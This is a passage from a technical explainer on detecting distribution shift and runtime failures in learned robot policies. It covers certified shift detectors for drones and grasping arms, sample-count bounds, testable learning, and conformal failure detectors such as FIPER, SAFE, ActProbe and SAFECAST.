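The drone was again a Parrot Swing with a simulated depth sensor. The policy was trained on simulated courses with nine obstacles each. Its cost on a course is zero if the drone stays at least a set distance, such as 50 centimetres, from every obstacle, and rises to one as the gap shrinks to nothing.

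Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two common methods based on the policy's output. The policy scores each possible manoeuvre, and these methods raise an alarm if the highest score is low, on the theory that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Maximum softmax probability uses the scores after they are converted to probabilities, and MaxLogit uses the raw scores.

The difference was largest on courses with only four obstacles. These look different from the training courses, but the drone's average performance on them was almost the same. The probability method raised an alarm for 100% of the test sets and MaxLogit for 98.6%, compared with 0.1% for Farid and colleagues' detectors. The alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar courses, but a company that grounded its drones after each one would lose many safe flights. Both output-based methods also raised alarms on more than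 5% of test sets from the training distribution.

However, they raised alarms at smaller increases in cost when the shift was harmful. They also need only the images, so they can raise an alarm before the drone comes near an obstacle.

Farid and colleagues pointed a fan at the real drone and increased the airflow to about 5 metres per second, with ten flights per setting. The depth image is the same in still and moving air, so the policy has no information about the wind until the wind has moved the drone. Therefore, no method that uses only the policy's output could have detected the wind. The policy performed worse as the wind increased, and both detectors flagged a shift at the highest wind speed.

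The other flights show that ten trials are often too few. In courses with narrower gaps, the evidence stayed well below the threshold, so the detectors did not declare a shift. The flights without wind raised no alarm either, although the real hall differs from the simulator. This is consistent with a good simulator but does not prove a match, because no alarm can also mean "unknown".

### Two failures or 161 successes

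The formulas show why the detectors can identify a mismatch quickly but take much longer to confirm a match. The counts below were calculated from those formulas and do not appear in the paper. They assume a certified failure rate of 10% and a 4% error allowance for the test trials.

After two failures in two trials, the interval detector's lower limit is $1 - \sqrt{\ln 25/4}$, or 10.3%, just above the certified 10%. Two straight failures are therefore enough to show a mismatch at the stated confidence, and three or four straight failures show it by a wider margin. Three failures in four trials are also enough. The published experiments with bowls took three or four trials, one or two more than the minimum.

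To declare a match, the detector needs an average cost far enough below the lower limit on the training cost, $\underline{C}$:

$$\underline{C} - \hat C_n \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

In the best case, the developers know the training failure rate exactly, so $\underline{C}$ is also 10%. Even then, the condition requires 161 trials without a failure.

Detecting a shift can take far fewer trials than confirming a match. If the failure rate is at most 10%, two straight failures have a probability of at most 1%, so they are strong evidence of a shift. A success is weak evidence of a match, because a robot that fails slightly more than 10% of the time also succeeds in nearly 90% of its attempts. The chance that such a robot gets through $n$ trials without a failure is about $0.9^n$, which only falls below 4% after 31 trials. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead of this exact calculation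 raises the 31 to 161.

Confirming a match is even harder with real certificates, because the lower limit is usually well below the upper one. The inequality in the paper's proof implies that an upper limit of 10% from 500 mugs comes with a lower limit of at most about 0.3%. Declaring a match would then take about 200,000 grasps without a failure, so the mug experiment could reveal a mismatch but could not realistically confirm a match.

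Another problem is that a "match" here means a failure rate no higher than the training rate, so a new environment exactly as hard as the old ones lies right on the boundary. More trials would only bring the measured failure rate closer to 10%, and the detector would return "unknown" indefinitely. Adding a tolerance solves this, so that a match means a failure rate at most a few percentage points above the training rate.

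| Tolerance | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | No number is enough |
| 5 points | 72 | 644 |
| 10 points | 41 | 161 |

The middle column describes a robot that performs better in the new environments than in the old ones. The last column is more realistic for a robot that performs equally well in both. With a tolerance of 5 points, the developer needs 644 new environments to confirm a match through performance. That is close to the 920 homes needed to certify the policy again from scratch with a 5-point margin at 99% confidence.

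The asymmetry between detecting a mismatch and confirming a match applies only to severe shifts. If the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the interval detector also needs about 161 trials to detect the change. For severe shifts, the asymmetry grows as the robot becomes more reliable. With a certified failure rate of 1%, two straight failures are still enough to prove a mismatch, while confirming a match without a tolerance takes about 16,000 trials without a failure.

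### What the verdict leaves open

The robot has to fail before the detector can raise an alarm. That is acceptable if it drops two bowls, but not if it spills two pans of boiling water. The robot must also be able to measure its cost. Farid and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a camera can show whether a grasp succeeded and a depth sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle. The assumption is less mild in a kitchen, where a robot may crack a glass without detecting it. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions predict the cost, so that the robot doesn't have to fail first.

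The developer also has to choose the number of trials in advance. A company that watches a stream of results for two failures in a row will eventually see them even if nothing has changed. At a steady failure rate of 10%, the first such pair appears after 110 trials on average. Extending the method to a continuous stream is also left for future work.

The result of a check on whether new environments match the old ones applies to the source of the new environments, not to the next environment. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* notes that a model can make a poor prediction on a single rare input even when the population has not changed.

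A confirmed match can also stop holding when the robot or its surroundings change. The same paper gives the example of a drone whose motors slowly wear out, so that a model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. In a household, the change might be a new lamp or a toddler who has learned to walk. The 644 trials that confirmed a match may then no longer apply, and repeating them takes as long as before.

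### Comparing images instead of outcomes

A robot could avoid these failures by comparing the new homes with what it saw in training before it attempts any task. It could photograph a few thousand kitchens and test whether the photos come from the same distribution as its training images. Statisticians call this closeness testing, or identity testing if one of the distributions is fully known, as it might be for a simulator.

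Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many samples closeness testing takes. If there are $k$ possible kinds of environment and the test must detect a difference of size $\varepsilon$, the number is, up to a constant factor,

$$\max\left\{\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

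If a kitchen has $d$ yes-or-no features, such as whether the table is glass or the blinds are down, there are $k = 2^d$ kinds of kitchen, so $k$ grows exponentially with the number of features. For large $d$, adding three features quadruples the number of samples needed. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) gives the number of samples for identity testing against a uniform distribution as $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$, which grows more slowly but still exponentially in $d$. The table applies both formulas with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a total variation distance of 5 percentage points, and omits constant factors.

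| Yes-or-no features | Both distributions unknown | Training distribution known and uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 220,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 23 million | 3.3 million |
| 100 | $2.5\times10^{21}$ | $1.1\times10^{17}$ |

Farid and colleagues' drone used depth images of 50 by 50 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the first formula would give a number with more than 500 digits.

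These tests are designed to detect any difference, even a harmless one. A useful test would have to accept small differences, since no two groups of homes are exactly alike. This tolerance increases the number of samples needed, because the test must reliably accept every small difference as well as reject every large one. In Farid and colleagues' test, a tolerance instead reduces the number of trials, because it weakens the claim that the trials must support. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves that, with tolerance for small differences, the number of samples grows roughly as $k/\log k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. For 30 features, that is about 52 million instead of 33,000, ignoring factors that depend on the sizes of the differences.

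Two approaches can avoid the need for exponentially many samples if the data have the right structure. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath (2016) showed in *Testing Ising Models* that the number of samples becomes manageable for Ising models, in which features influence one another only in pairs. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) compares distributions after blurring them, so that tiny differences no longer matter. Its method gives valid limits without assumptions about the distributions, but in high dimensions it still needs exponentially many samples if the data are spread out in every direction. The method may work better for photographs of kitchens, which are not spread out like this because most combinations of pixels do not look like a kitchen. But a developer would need evidence that the data have the structure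 the test relies on.

### Testing only the differences that matter

A robot doesn't need to know whether two collections of kitchens are identical, only whether its policy will still work. Learning theorists have studied this question for classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer for each input. The closest robotic equivalent is a program that looks at an object and predicts whether a certain grasp will hold. A standard result, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, uses as his starting point, has the form

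$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \mathrm{disc} + \lambda.$$

For each rule in a chosen class of simple rules, we can compare how often the classifier disagrees with it on training inputs and on test inputs. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest increase from training to test for any rule in the class. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled images, and the number they need depends on how complex the class is, not on the number of possible images. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

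This solves the problem of sample size, but all known methods of calculating the discrepancy take exponential time even for basic classes of rules, according to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. They therefore let the learner, which receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, either reject the test set or accept it and return a classifier. With high probability, the classifier's test error must be at most $\varepsilon$ whenever the learner accepts, and the learner must accept whenever the training and test inputs have the same distribution. The learner may reject test sets drawn from a different distribution, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the new environments.

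One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. For 100 features, there are 5,150 moments with up to two factors and about 4.6 million with up to four, both tiny compared with $2^{100}$. If any moment differs too much between the training and test data, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

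The method is valid for rules that lie between two polynomials with a small average squared gap. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, a polynomial that is close to the true rule in training is also close to it in the test environments, even if the two distributions differ in other ways.

Another method looks for inputs on which rules that fit the training data disagree. A halfspace is a rule that answers yes or no by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold. It might predict that a grasp will hold if a weighted sum of the object's width, weight and slipperiness is low enough. The training data determine the weights only approximately, so halfspaces that fit the data can still disagree about some objects. The learner accepts the test set if few of its objects fall in this region of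 disagreement. A kitchen with a vase in front of the coffee machine would also fall in such a region.

Klivans and colleagues proved that efficient learners of this kind exist for several simple classes:

| Class of rules | Required training distribution | Running time, for $d$ features and error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, a family that includes the bell curve | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
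| General halfspaces, if one fits perfectly | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform over yes-or-no features | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

They also handle combinations of several halfspaces and shallow logical formulas. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extended the approach to some neural networks, provided that extreme inputs are rare enough in the training distribution. Its fastest algorithm covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a policy that reads camera images. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept small shifts.

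Other natural classes are provably hard, including monotone rules. A rule is monotone if switching on a feature never turns a yes into a no, as when more clutter never makes a task easier. For a fixed error, ordinary learning of monotone rules takes time that grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning them with a valid check for shift takes at least about $2^{d}$. With 100 features, ignoring constants, that is $10^{30}$ steps instead of a thousand.

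The positive results also depend on a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and data from training kitchens isn't Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such an assumption, even halfspaces are as hard to learn in this way as certain logical formulas for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm in decades. The same paper shows that this difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can get correct answers for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. A simulator can provide such answers for grasps, though only as accurately as it models the objects.

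The paper's main theorem shows how to turn a learner that can reject only whole test sets into one that can reject single inputs. When the original learner rejects a set, it has found a difference between training and test inputs, which makes it possible to guess slightly better than chance whether any single input came from training or test. The construction combines many such guesses to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs. A robot with such a filter could work in most kitchens in a block of flats and decline the few unfamiliar ones, although the guarantee would still be an average over the block.

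None of these methods can measure $\lambda$, the best available rule's training error plus its test error, which is large if the right answer has changed between training and test. Stavropoulos notes that $\lambda$ cannot generally be estimated without test labels, but he does tighten the rest of the guarantee. If the best rule is wrong 4% of the time and there is no shift, the standard guarantee for testable learning allows an error of about 12%, while his allows about 8%, which is $\lambda$ alone.

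For a household robot, a change in $\lambda$ could mean that a new family keeps its plastic bowls out of the dishwasher, while all the training families put theirs in. The kitchen and the bowls look the same, so comparing images won't reveal the difference. Farid and colleagues' test can detect it after a few ruined bowls, if someone tells the robot that ruined bowls count as failures.

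## Failure detectors, from a certified predictor to general-purpose robots

The tests with bowls and wind take several attempts in a new place and can raise an alarm only after the robot has failed. A failure detector instead monitors the attempt in progress, and its alarm is useful only if there is still time to stop. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained such a detector for existing policies and proved limits on its errors.

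The researchers must be able to run the policy, but they don't need to know how it works. They run it in thousands of training environments and record where it fails. A second neural network then learns to predict those failures from the robot's latest images, updating its prediction with each new image.

A detector correctly predicts a failure if it raises at least one alarm before the failure happens. An alarm in a rollout that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failure with no earlier alarm is a missed failure. The detector is therefore either right or wrong on each rollout, just as a policy gets one score per rollout. This means the PAC-Bayes bound from the earlier drone and grasping certificates also applies to detectors, with a probability distribution over detectors replacing the one over policies.

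### Why missed failures need their own limit

The simplest certificate of this kind limits the share of all rollouts in which the detector is wrong. That share is a poor measure of the detector when the policy rarely fails. If the policy fails in 2% of rollouts, a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 2% of them.

Farid and colleagues show with a small example that more training data does not solve this problem. A robot observes a number between −1 and 1, and a hidden random number from the same range is added to it. The robot fails if the sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Even when the robot observes the highest possible number, failure is only as likely as success. A detector that minimises its total errors therefore never raises an alarm, and it misses every failure however much data it has.

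Their solution is to weight the two error rates separately and limit the sum

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{miss}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of failed rollouts that get no timely alarm, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the share of successful rollouts that get an alarm. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to missed failures. The limit applies only to missed failures when $\lambda = 0$ and only to false alarms when $\lambda = 1$.

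Bounding the rate of missed failures requires data with many failures, because the bound depends on how often the rarer outcome occurs. For a finished detector, the earlier Hoeffding calculation applies, so a 5-point margin at 99% confidence takes about 920 failed rollouts. A more reliable policy needs more rollouts to produce that many failures, about 3,700 if it fails a quarter of the time and 92,000 if it fails once in 100 rollouts.

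### The drone and the mugs

The drone is again a Parrot Swing with simulated depth images. The detector runs 20 times a second on the last four images. Since the drone needs about half a second to stop, the alarm has to come at least ten images before a collision. After an alarm, the drone stops and lands.

Farid and colleagues tested the drone on two kinds of course, one with randomly placed obstacles and one with added obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. On the second kind, the drone crashed about half the time because it chose its curved path from the first image alone. The team used 10,000 simulated courses to build the detector's prior and another 10,000 to compute the bound.

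In the grasping test, an arm with a camera on its wrist had to lift one of three mugs. An attempt failed if the mug stayed on the table or the gripper pressed on the mug with more than 20 newtons. The researchers tested three versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training, with 5,000 simulated environments for the prior and 5,000 for the bound.

| Test | Policy's failure rate | Certified limit on detector errors | Detector errors in simulation | Detector errors on the real robot |
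|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 in 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 in 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 in 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 in 30 |
| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 in 30 |

The limits are close to the error rates measured in simulation, and the detectors are useful. On the random courses, the detector is wrong 10.1% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be wrong 25.3% of the time. But the overall limit of 12.8% would hold even if the detector missed half of all crashes, provided it made no other errors. The separate limits rule this out, and the error rates measured on 20,000 further simulated courses stayed close to them.

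On the real drone, all three errors were false alarms. The detector stopped the drone every time it was going to crash, 11 times in all, which the researchers confirmed by repeating those flights without the detector. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. On the real arm, the detectors raised eight false alarms and missed two failures in 90 attempts.

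### The detector has a training distribution too

The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same source as the detector's training environments. Farid and colleagues describe the courses with hidden obstacles as adversarial, and they were hard for the policy, but the detector had trained on thousands of courses of this kind. Researchers can therefore certify a detector for environments outside its policy's training distribution, but only if they can sample those environments and let the policy fail there. With 20,000 courses and a failure rate of 51.4%, that meant about 10,000 simulated crashes.

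The worst-case calculation for policies also applies to detectors when the new environments come from a different source. Under the cap of 0.082, which covered the change from thin to thicker cylinders, a 12.8% limit on the detector's error rate rises to about 28%. That is higher than the 25.3% error rate a detector would have on the original random courses if it never raised an alarm.

### Nineteen successful rollouts

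Few companies would let a household robot fail thousands of times to train its detector. Several recent detectors therefore use a method called conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold from successful rollouts alone.

Suppose the table-clearing arm has a score that rises when its movements become erratic. Its makers run the arm until they have 19 successful rollouts and record the highest score in each. The largest of these 19 values is 2.6, so they set the alarm threshold there. If another successful rollout comes from the same source as the first 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new rollout therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of exceeding the threshold and raising a false alarm.

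In general, with $n$ successful rollouts and a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the recorded scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For 19 rollouts and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score. For 18 rollouts, $k$ is also 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The lowest limit that 18 rollouts allow is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 rollouts. With 99 rollouts, the threshold is the 95th score, and a single unusual rollout no longer determines it.

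The argument requires only that the old and new successful rollouts be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. The argument holds regardless of how the score works or how large the policy is.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts the makers might have collected. A particular set may contain no rollout with a high score, which leaves the threshold too low. The true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. In Farid and colleagues' small example, the average error of the conformal detectors was within the 5% limit, but many individual detectors exceeded it. To be 99% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the makers would need 90 successful rollouts and would again set the threshold at the highest score.

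### What successes cannot show about failures

Conformal prediction from successful rollouts limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the score were a random number drawn afresh for each rollout, the 5% limit on false alarms would still hold, but the detector would catch only 5% of failures. The 19 successful rollouts don't show whether a failing robot would score higher.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present a proposition showing how reliably their detector, FIPER, recognises successes. They acknowledge that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

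With 19 failed rollouts, the makers of the table-clearing arm could apply the same reasoning in reverse, recording the highest score before each failure and setting the threshold just below the lowest of these values. The chance of missing the next failure would then be at most 5%, provided that it came from the same source as the earlier ones. That condition may not hold in a new kitchen, where the robot can fail in new ways. The threshold might also be so low that most successful rollouts would trigger an alarm. One threshold can keep both error rates low only if the score separates successes from failures well.

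### Signals from images, network features and actions

Since the threshold can't make a poor score informative, the main difference between recent detectors is the signal that they use.

FAIL-Detect, from 2025, looks for unusual observations. According to Römer and colleagues, it learns which values of the policy's compressed representation of its camera images are normal in successful rollouts, and raises an alarm when the current value is improbable. It doesn't need examples of failures, but it may raise an alarm in a new situation that the policy can handle.

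FIPER is meant to avoid such alarms by combining two signals, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. To measure unfamiliarity, Römer and colleagues use two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained on successful rollouts to reproduce these lists. It does so less accurately when an observation is unfamiliar, so the gap between the two lists serves as the measure of unfamiliarity.

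To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy for the same observation, sorts them into bins, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread over the bins. Variance would be misleading when, for example, an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because a confident policy then produces two tight groups of actions, with high variance but low entropy. FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds.

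SAFE, also from 2025, works with VLAs and uses the model's internal features, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. A small network trained on successful and failed rollouts estimates the risk of failure from these features. SAFE needs access to the features, which companies with closed models may not give.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the actions. Many policies plan a sequence of $H$ actions, carry out the first $s$, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap by $H-s$ steps. ActProbe measures how much the new plan disagrees with the old one over these steps:

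$$\frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\big\lVert a^{\text{old}}_{t+i}-a^{\text{new}}_{t+i}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of values in each action. A large value means that the policy keeps changing its plan. The other signal is the overall size of the planned actions, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small network combines the two signals with the elapsed time and the task description. It has about 24,000 parameters, takes about 3 milliseconds per plan, and learns from both successes and failures.

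| Detector | Signal | Training rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Unusual observations | Successes only |
| SAFE | Internal features of the VLA | Successes and failures |
| FIPER | Unusual observations together with uncertain actions | Successes only, 10 or 50 per task |
| ActProbe | Changes of plan and size of actions | Successes and failures, up to 50 rollouts per task |

### Accuracy, false alarms and lead time

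Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with other detectors on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing details such as the sizes of blocks and the position of the rope. They measured accuracy as the average of two rates, the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one. FIPER's accuracy was 78% overall, compared with 69% for the score used by FAIL-Detect, and ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. FIPER raised its correct alarms after 30% of the maximum rollout length on average, compared with 35% for FAIL-Detect's score.

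These headline figures use a threshold that the false-alarm proof doesn't cover. The researchers also published results for two thresholds that it does cover.

| FIPER's threshold | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm | Average time of correct alarms | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time, used for the headline figures | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum | No |
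| Conformal, changes over time | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |

The higher detection rate and the earlier warnings therefore come with false alarms in about a third of successful rollouts. A household robot that stopped this often would annoy its owner, although that false alarm rate might be acceptable when a failure could injure someone.

The two thresholds covered by the proof also produced more false alarms than their settings suggest, averaging 13% and 16% across limits from 1% to 10%. The proof still holds, but it covers only successful rollouts from the same source as the calibration rollouts, and the tests included changed objects and positions. The real tasks also had only ten calibration rollouts each, too few to guarantee a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

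An alarm after 30% of the maximum rollout length can come too late. If the maximum is one minute, the average correct alarm comes after 18 seconds, when the robot may already have dropped a glass. The drone experiment set a stricter standard. An alarm counted only if it came before the crash, and the drone needed half a second to stop.

Huang and colleagues measured how well detectors separate successes from failures during the first quarter of a rollout. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed rollout higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for random guessing. Detectors do considerably better as the rollout continues. In one set of tests with OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA, ActProbe's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks rose from 73% after a quarter of the rollout to 81% after half and 99% by the end.

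The last figure is less impressive than it looks because ActProbe can recognise many late failures from the elapsed time, which it receives as an input. Successful rollouts end when the robot finishes, while many failed ones continue until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found the same effect in detectors that add up scores over the entire rollout. Those detectors recognised failures mainly by the length of the rollout.

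### Tasks that the detector has not seen

A detector for a general-purpose robot should also work on tasks for which nobody has collected rollouts. Huang and colleagues tested this with four combinations of policy and simulator. They trained the detectors on some tasks and tested them on others, which were new to the detectors but not necessarily to the policies. The table gives averages over the four combinations, calculated from the published values for the first quarter of each rollout.

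| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 76% | 74% | 2 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 75% | 62% | 13 |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 68% | 61% | 7 |

SAFE and ActProbe perform about equally well on seen tasks, but SAFE's performance drops much more on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues think this happens because the internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small network learns details of the training tasks. The drop varied greatly between policies. For the simpler version of SAFE, it was 18 points with the VLA π0 and 3 points with π0.5. The researchers say they fitted FAIL-Detect's score to action sequences instead of observations, so its row may not reflect how the original would perform.

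The FIPER paper reports no results on unseen tasks because it covers only policies that do a single task each. Huang and colleagues tried a version of FIPER with π0.5, and it reached 67% on seen tasks and 71% on unseen ones. ActProbe did slightly better in the same comparison, reaching 70% and 72%.

The best average on unseen tasks is 74%, which means that given one successful and one failed rollout, even the best detector gives the successful one a higher failure score about a quarter of the time. Such a detector is useful for choosing which rollouts a person should watch. But if it had to catch nearly every failure in the first quarter of a rollout, it would also interrupt many successes.

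ActProbe also depends on a suitable task description. For tasks such as opening doors and drawers, replacing the description with one from an unrelated type of task reduced the value from 83% to 49%, no better than chance. A description of a similar task reduced it only to 78%.

The action signals can also miss failures, because a policy that is confidently wrong may still make smooth, consistent plans. The table-clearing arm can keep closing its gripper beside a glass without changing its plan or moving abruptly, so ActProbe might not react until the attempt has run unusually long.

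The test on a real robot was much less successful. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on a simulated arm, set its threshold there, and applied it to recordings of a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It judged 6 of 12 rollouts correctly for the pear and 5 of 12 for the carton, compared with 2 and 3 for the simpler version of SAFE. But always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct for at least 6 of the 12 rollouts on each task.

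### A changed scene and an unchanged threshold

The humanoid test changed the robot, the objects and the camera images but kept the threshold from the simulator. The conformal guarantee does not cover this case, because the new rollouts are not exchangeable with the simulated ones.

In the example with 19 rollouts, suppose the arm moves to a darker kitchen where its movements are a little less steady, even when it succeeds. If the highest score in each rollout rises by 0.5, every success that would have peaked between 2.1 and 2.6 now raises a false alarm. If one in five successful rollouts is in a kitchen unlike the calibration kitchens, and all of those raise an alarm, the total false-alarm rate can reach 24%. The shift can also lower the scores of failed rollouts, so that the detector misses more of them, and the original guarantee did not limit missed failures.

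Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured the effect on SAFE in August 2026. They set its thresholds on ordinary rollouts and then tested it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and tasks, and changed starting positions. They used a score called F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct, $P$, with the share of failures that the detector catches, $R$:

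$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With π0 on a real arm and a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, SAFE scored 0.17. If its alarms were correct at least as often as those of a detector that raises an alarm in every rollout, SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures. Keeping a threshold unchanged can therefore cause a detector to raise almost no alarms when they are most needed.

The signal can also weaken, and no new threshold can correct that. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (June 2026), Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the policy's success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal features to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, then tested how well it picked out the last 15. Its ROC-AUC was 97% when the image had the same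 black rectangle, but only 69% when they shifted the image sideways instead. Even the 97% may be too optimistic, because the training and test rollouts used the same tasks and starting positions.

They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the individual steps in ordinary rollouts scored above it. The best version of the detector raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per ordinary rollout. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 ordinary rollouts, but a 5% limit on individual steps allows many interruptions, because 5% of a 300-step rollout is 15 steps. The conformal method in the 19-rollout example avoids this problem by using only the highest score in each rollout.

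Mahato and Ren call their threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee" because the conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data and doesn't automatically hold when steps depend on one another or deployment conditions change. Even a threshold calibrated correctly in one kitchen may therefore lose its guarantee in another.

Mahato and Ren also tried an action-based detector, which slightly shifted the camera image several times and measured how much the resulting actions differed. Its ROC-AUC was 50%, the same as guessing. ActProbe instead compares successive plans or, for OpenVLA, successive actions. With OpenVLA, it reached a ROC-AUC of 74% to 76% in the first quarter of the rollout. The two results come from different tests, but they show that a poor result for one action signal doesn't rule out another.

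### Calibrating on deliberate changes

SAFECAST addresses this problem by including likely changes in the detector's data. Rajaprakash and colleagues add a distracting object to the scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then rerun the unchanged policy. They use these extra rollouts to train the detector, set its threshold, or both. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%.

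| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Extra rollouts for the threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Extra rollouts for training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Extra rollouts for both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The extra rollouts helped in nearly every case, but on this measure, training on them helped more than using them to recalibrate the threshold. That would make sense if the shift had weakened the signal as well as moved the scores. On another measure in the paper, based on how the two error rates change with the threshold, using the rollouts for both worked best.

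With π0 on the real arm, every version had a lower F1 score than a detector that raises an alarm in every rollout. Such a detector is useless in practice, and it scores well partly because the policy failed often in these tests. But the repaired detectors still missed many failures. At a false-alarm limit of 10%, training on the extra rollouts raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.45, and a score of 0.45 corresponds to catching about a third of the failures.

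Real rollouts are expensive, so Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector in simulation and used real rollouts only to set the threshold. This detector scored 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data. The gain is modest, but it suggests that simulated failures can replace some of the failures a company would otherwise have to cause on hardware.

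More variety didn't always help. When the researchers also varied lighting, table texture and other details, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They also state that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and that the detector may still perform poorly if deployment brings changes unlike the ones they tried.

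Updating the policy can also make a threshold obsolete. Huang and colleagues used ActProbe during policy training to end practice rollouts early if they were likely to fail. The scores of successful rollouts changed as the policy improved, so the researchers retrained the detector and reset its threshold after every update. A company that sends its household robots a new policy each month would need to recalibrate their detectors monthly too.

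The most direct fix is to calibrate the detector where the robot will work. Nineteen successful rollouts in a customer's kitchen would give a valid 5% limit on false alarms there, as long as the kitchen, the tasks and the policy stayed the same. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time, as Figure's did in its 30 rented homes, would need about 34 attempts to get 19 successes, and the other 15 or so would fail. Even if the detector caught all 15 failures, its miss rate in that kitchen could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

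## Robotaxis outside their expected conditions

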